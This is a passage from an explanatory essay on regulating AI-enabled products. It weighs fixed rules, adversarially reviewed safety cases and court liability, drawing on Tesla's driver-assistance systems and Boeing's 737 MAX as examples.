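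Fixed rules are easy to check, are harder for a company to argue its way around, and let regulators compare manufacturers. But they go out of date, and Tesla argued that its neural network was incompatible with rules written for predictable, rule-based systems. Once a regulator grants an exemption, somebody has to argue that the product is safe without the rule, so a regime of fixed rules can also come to rely on much the same kind of argument as a safety case.

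Detailed requirements don't prevent weak arguments elsewhere either. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. A reviewer looking for defeaters would have asked whether the two versions were the same, but a checklist could have included that question too.

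Liability gives a company a reason to look for hazards that no regulator has thought of, and a court can order the company to hand over internal documents. But a lawsuit comes after the injury. Six years after a fatal 2019 crash that involved Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable and awarded $243 million, techyes reports. Tesla has settled other cases or persuaded courts to dismiss them, and a settlement can keep the evidence private.

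For most AI-enabled products, it makes sense to combine fixed rules, safety cases and liability. A driver-assistance system could be subject to a fixed rule against exceeding the speed limit, since a regulator can test that directly. A safety case with a hostile reviewer is better suited to judging whether the system recognises pedestrians well enough in a particular city. If both fail, an injured pedestrian should still be able to sue, and later reviewers may learn what to ask from the documents disclosed in court.
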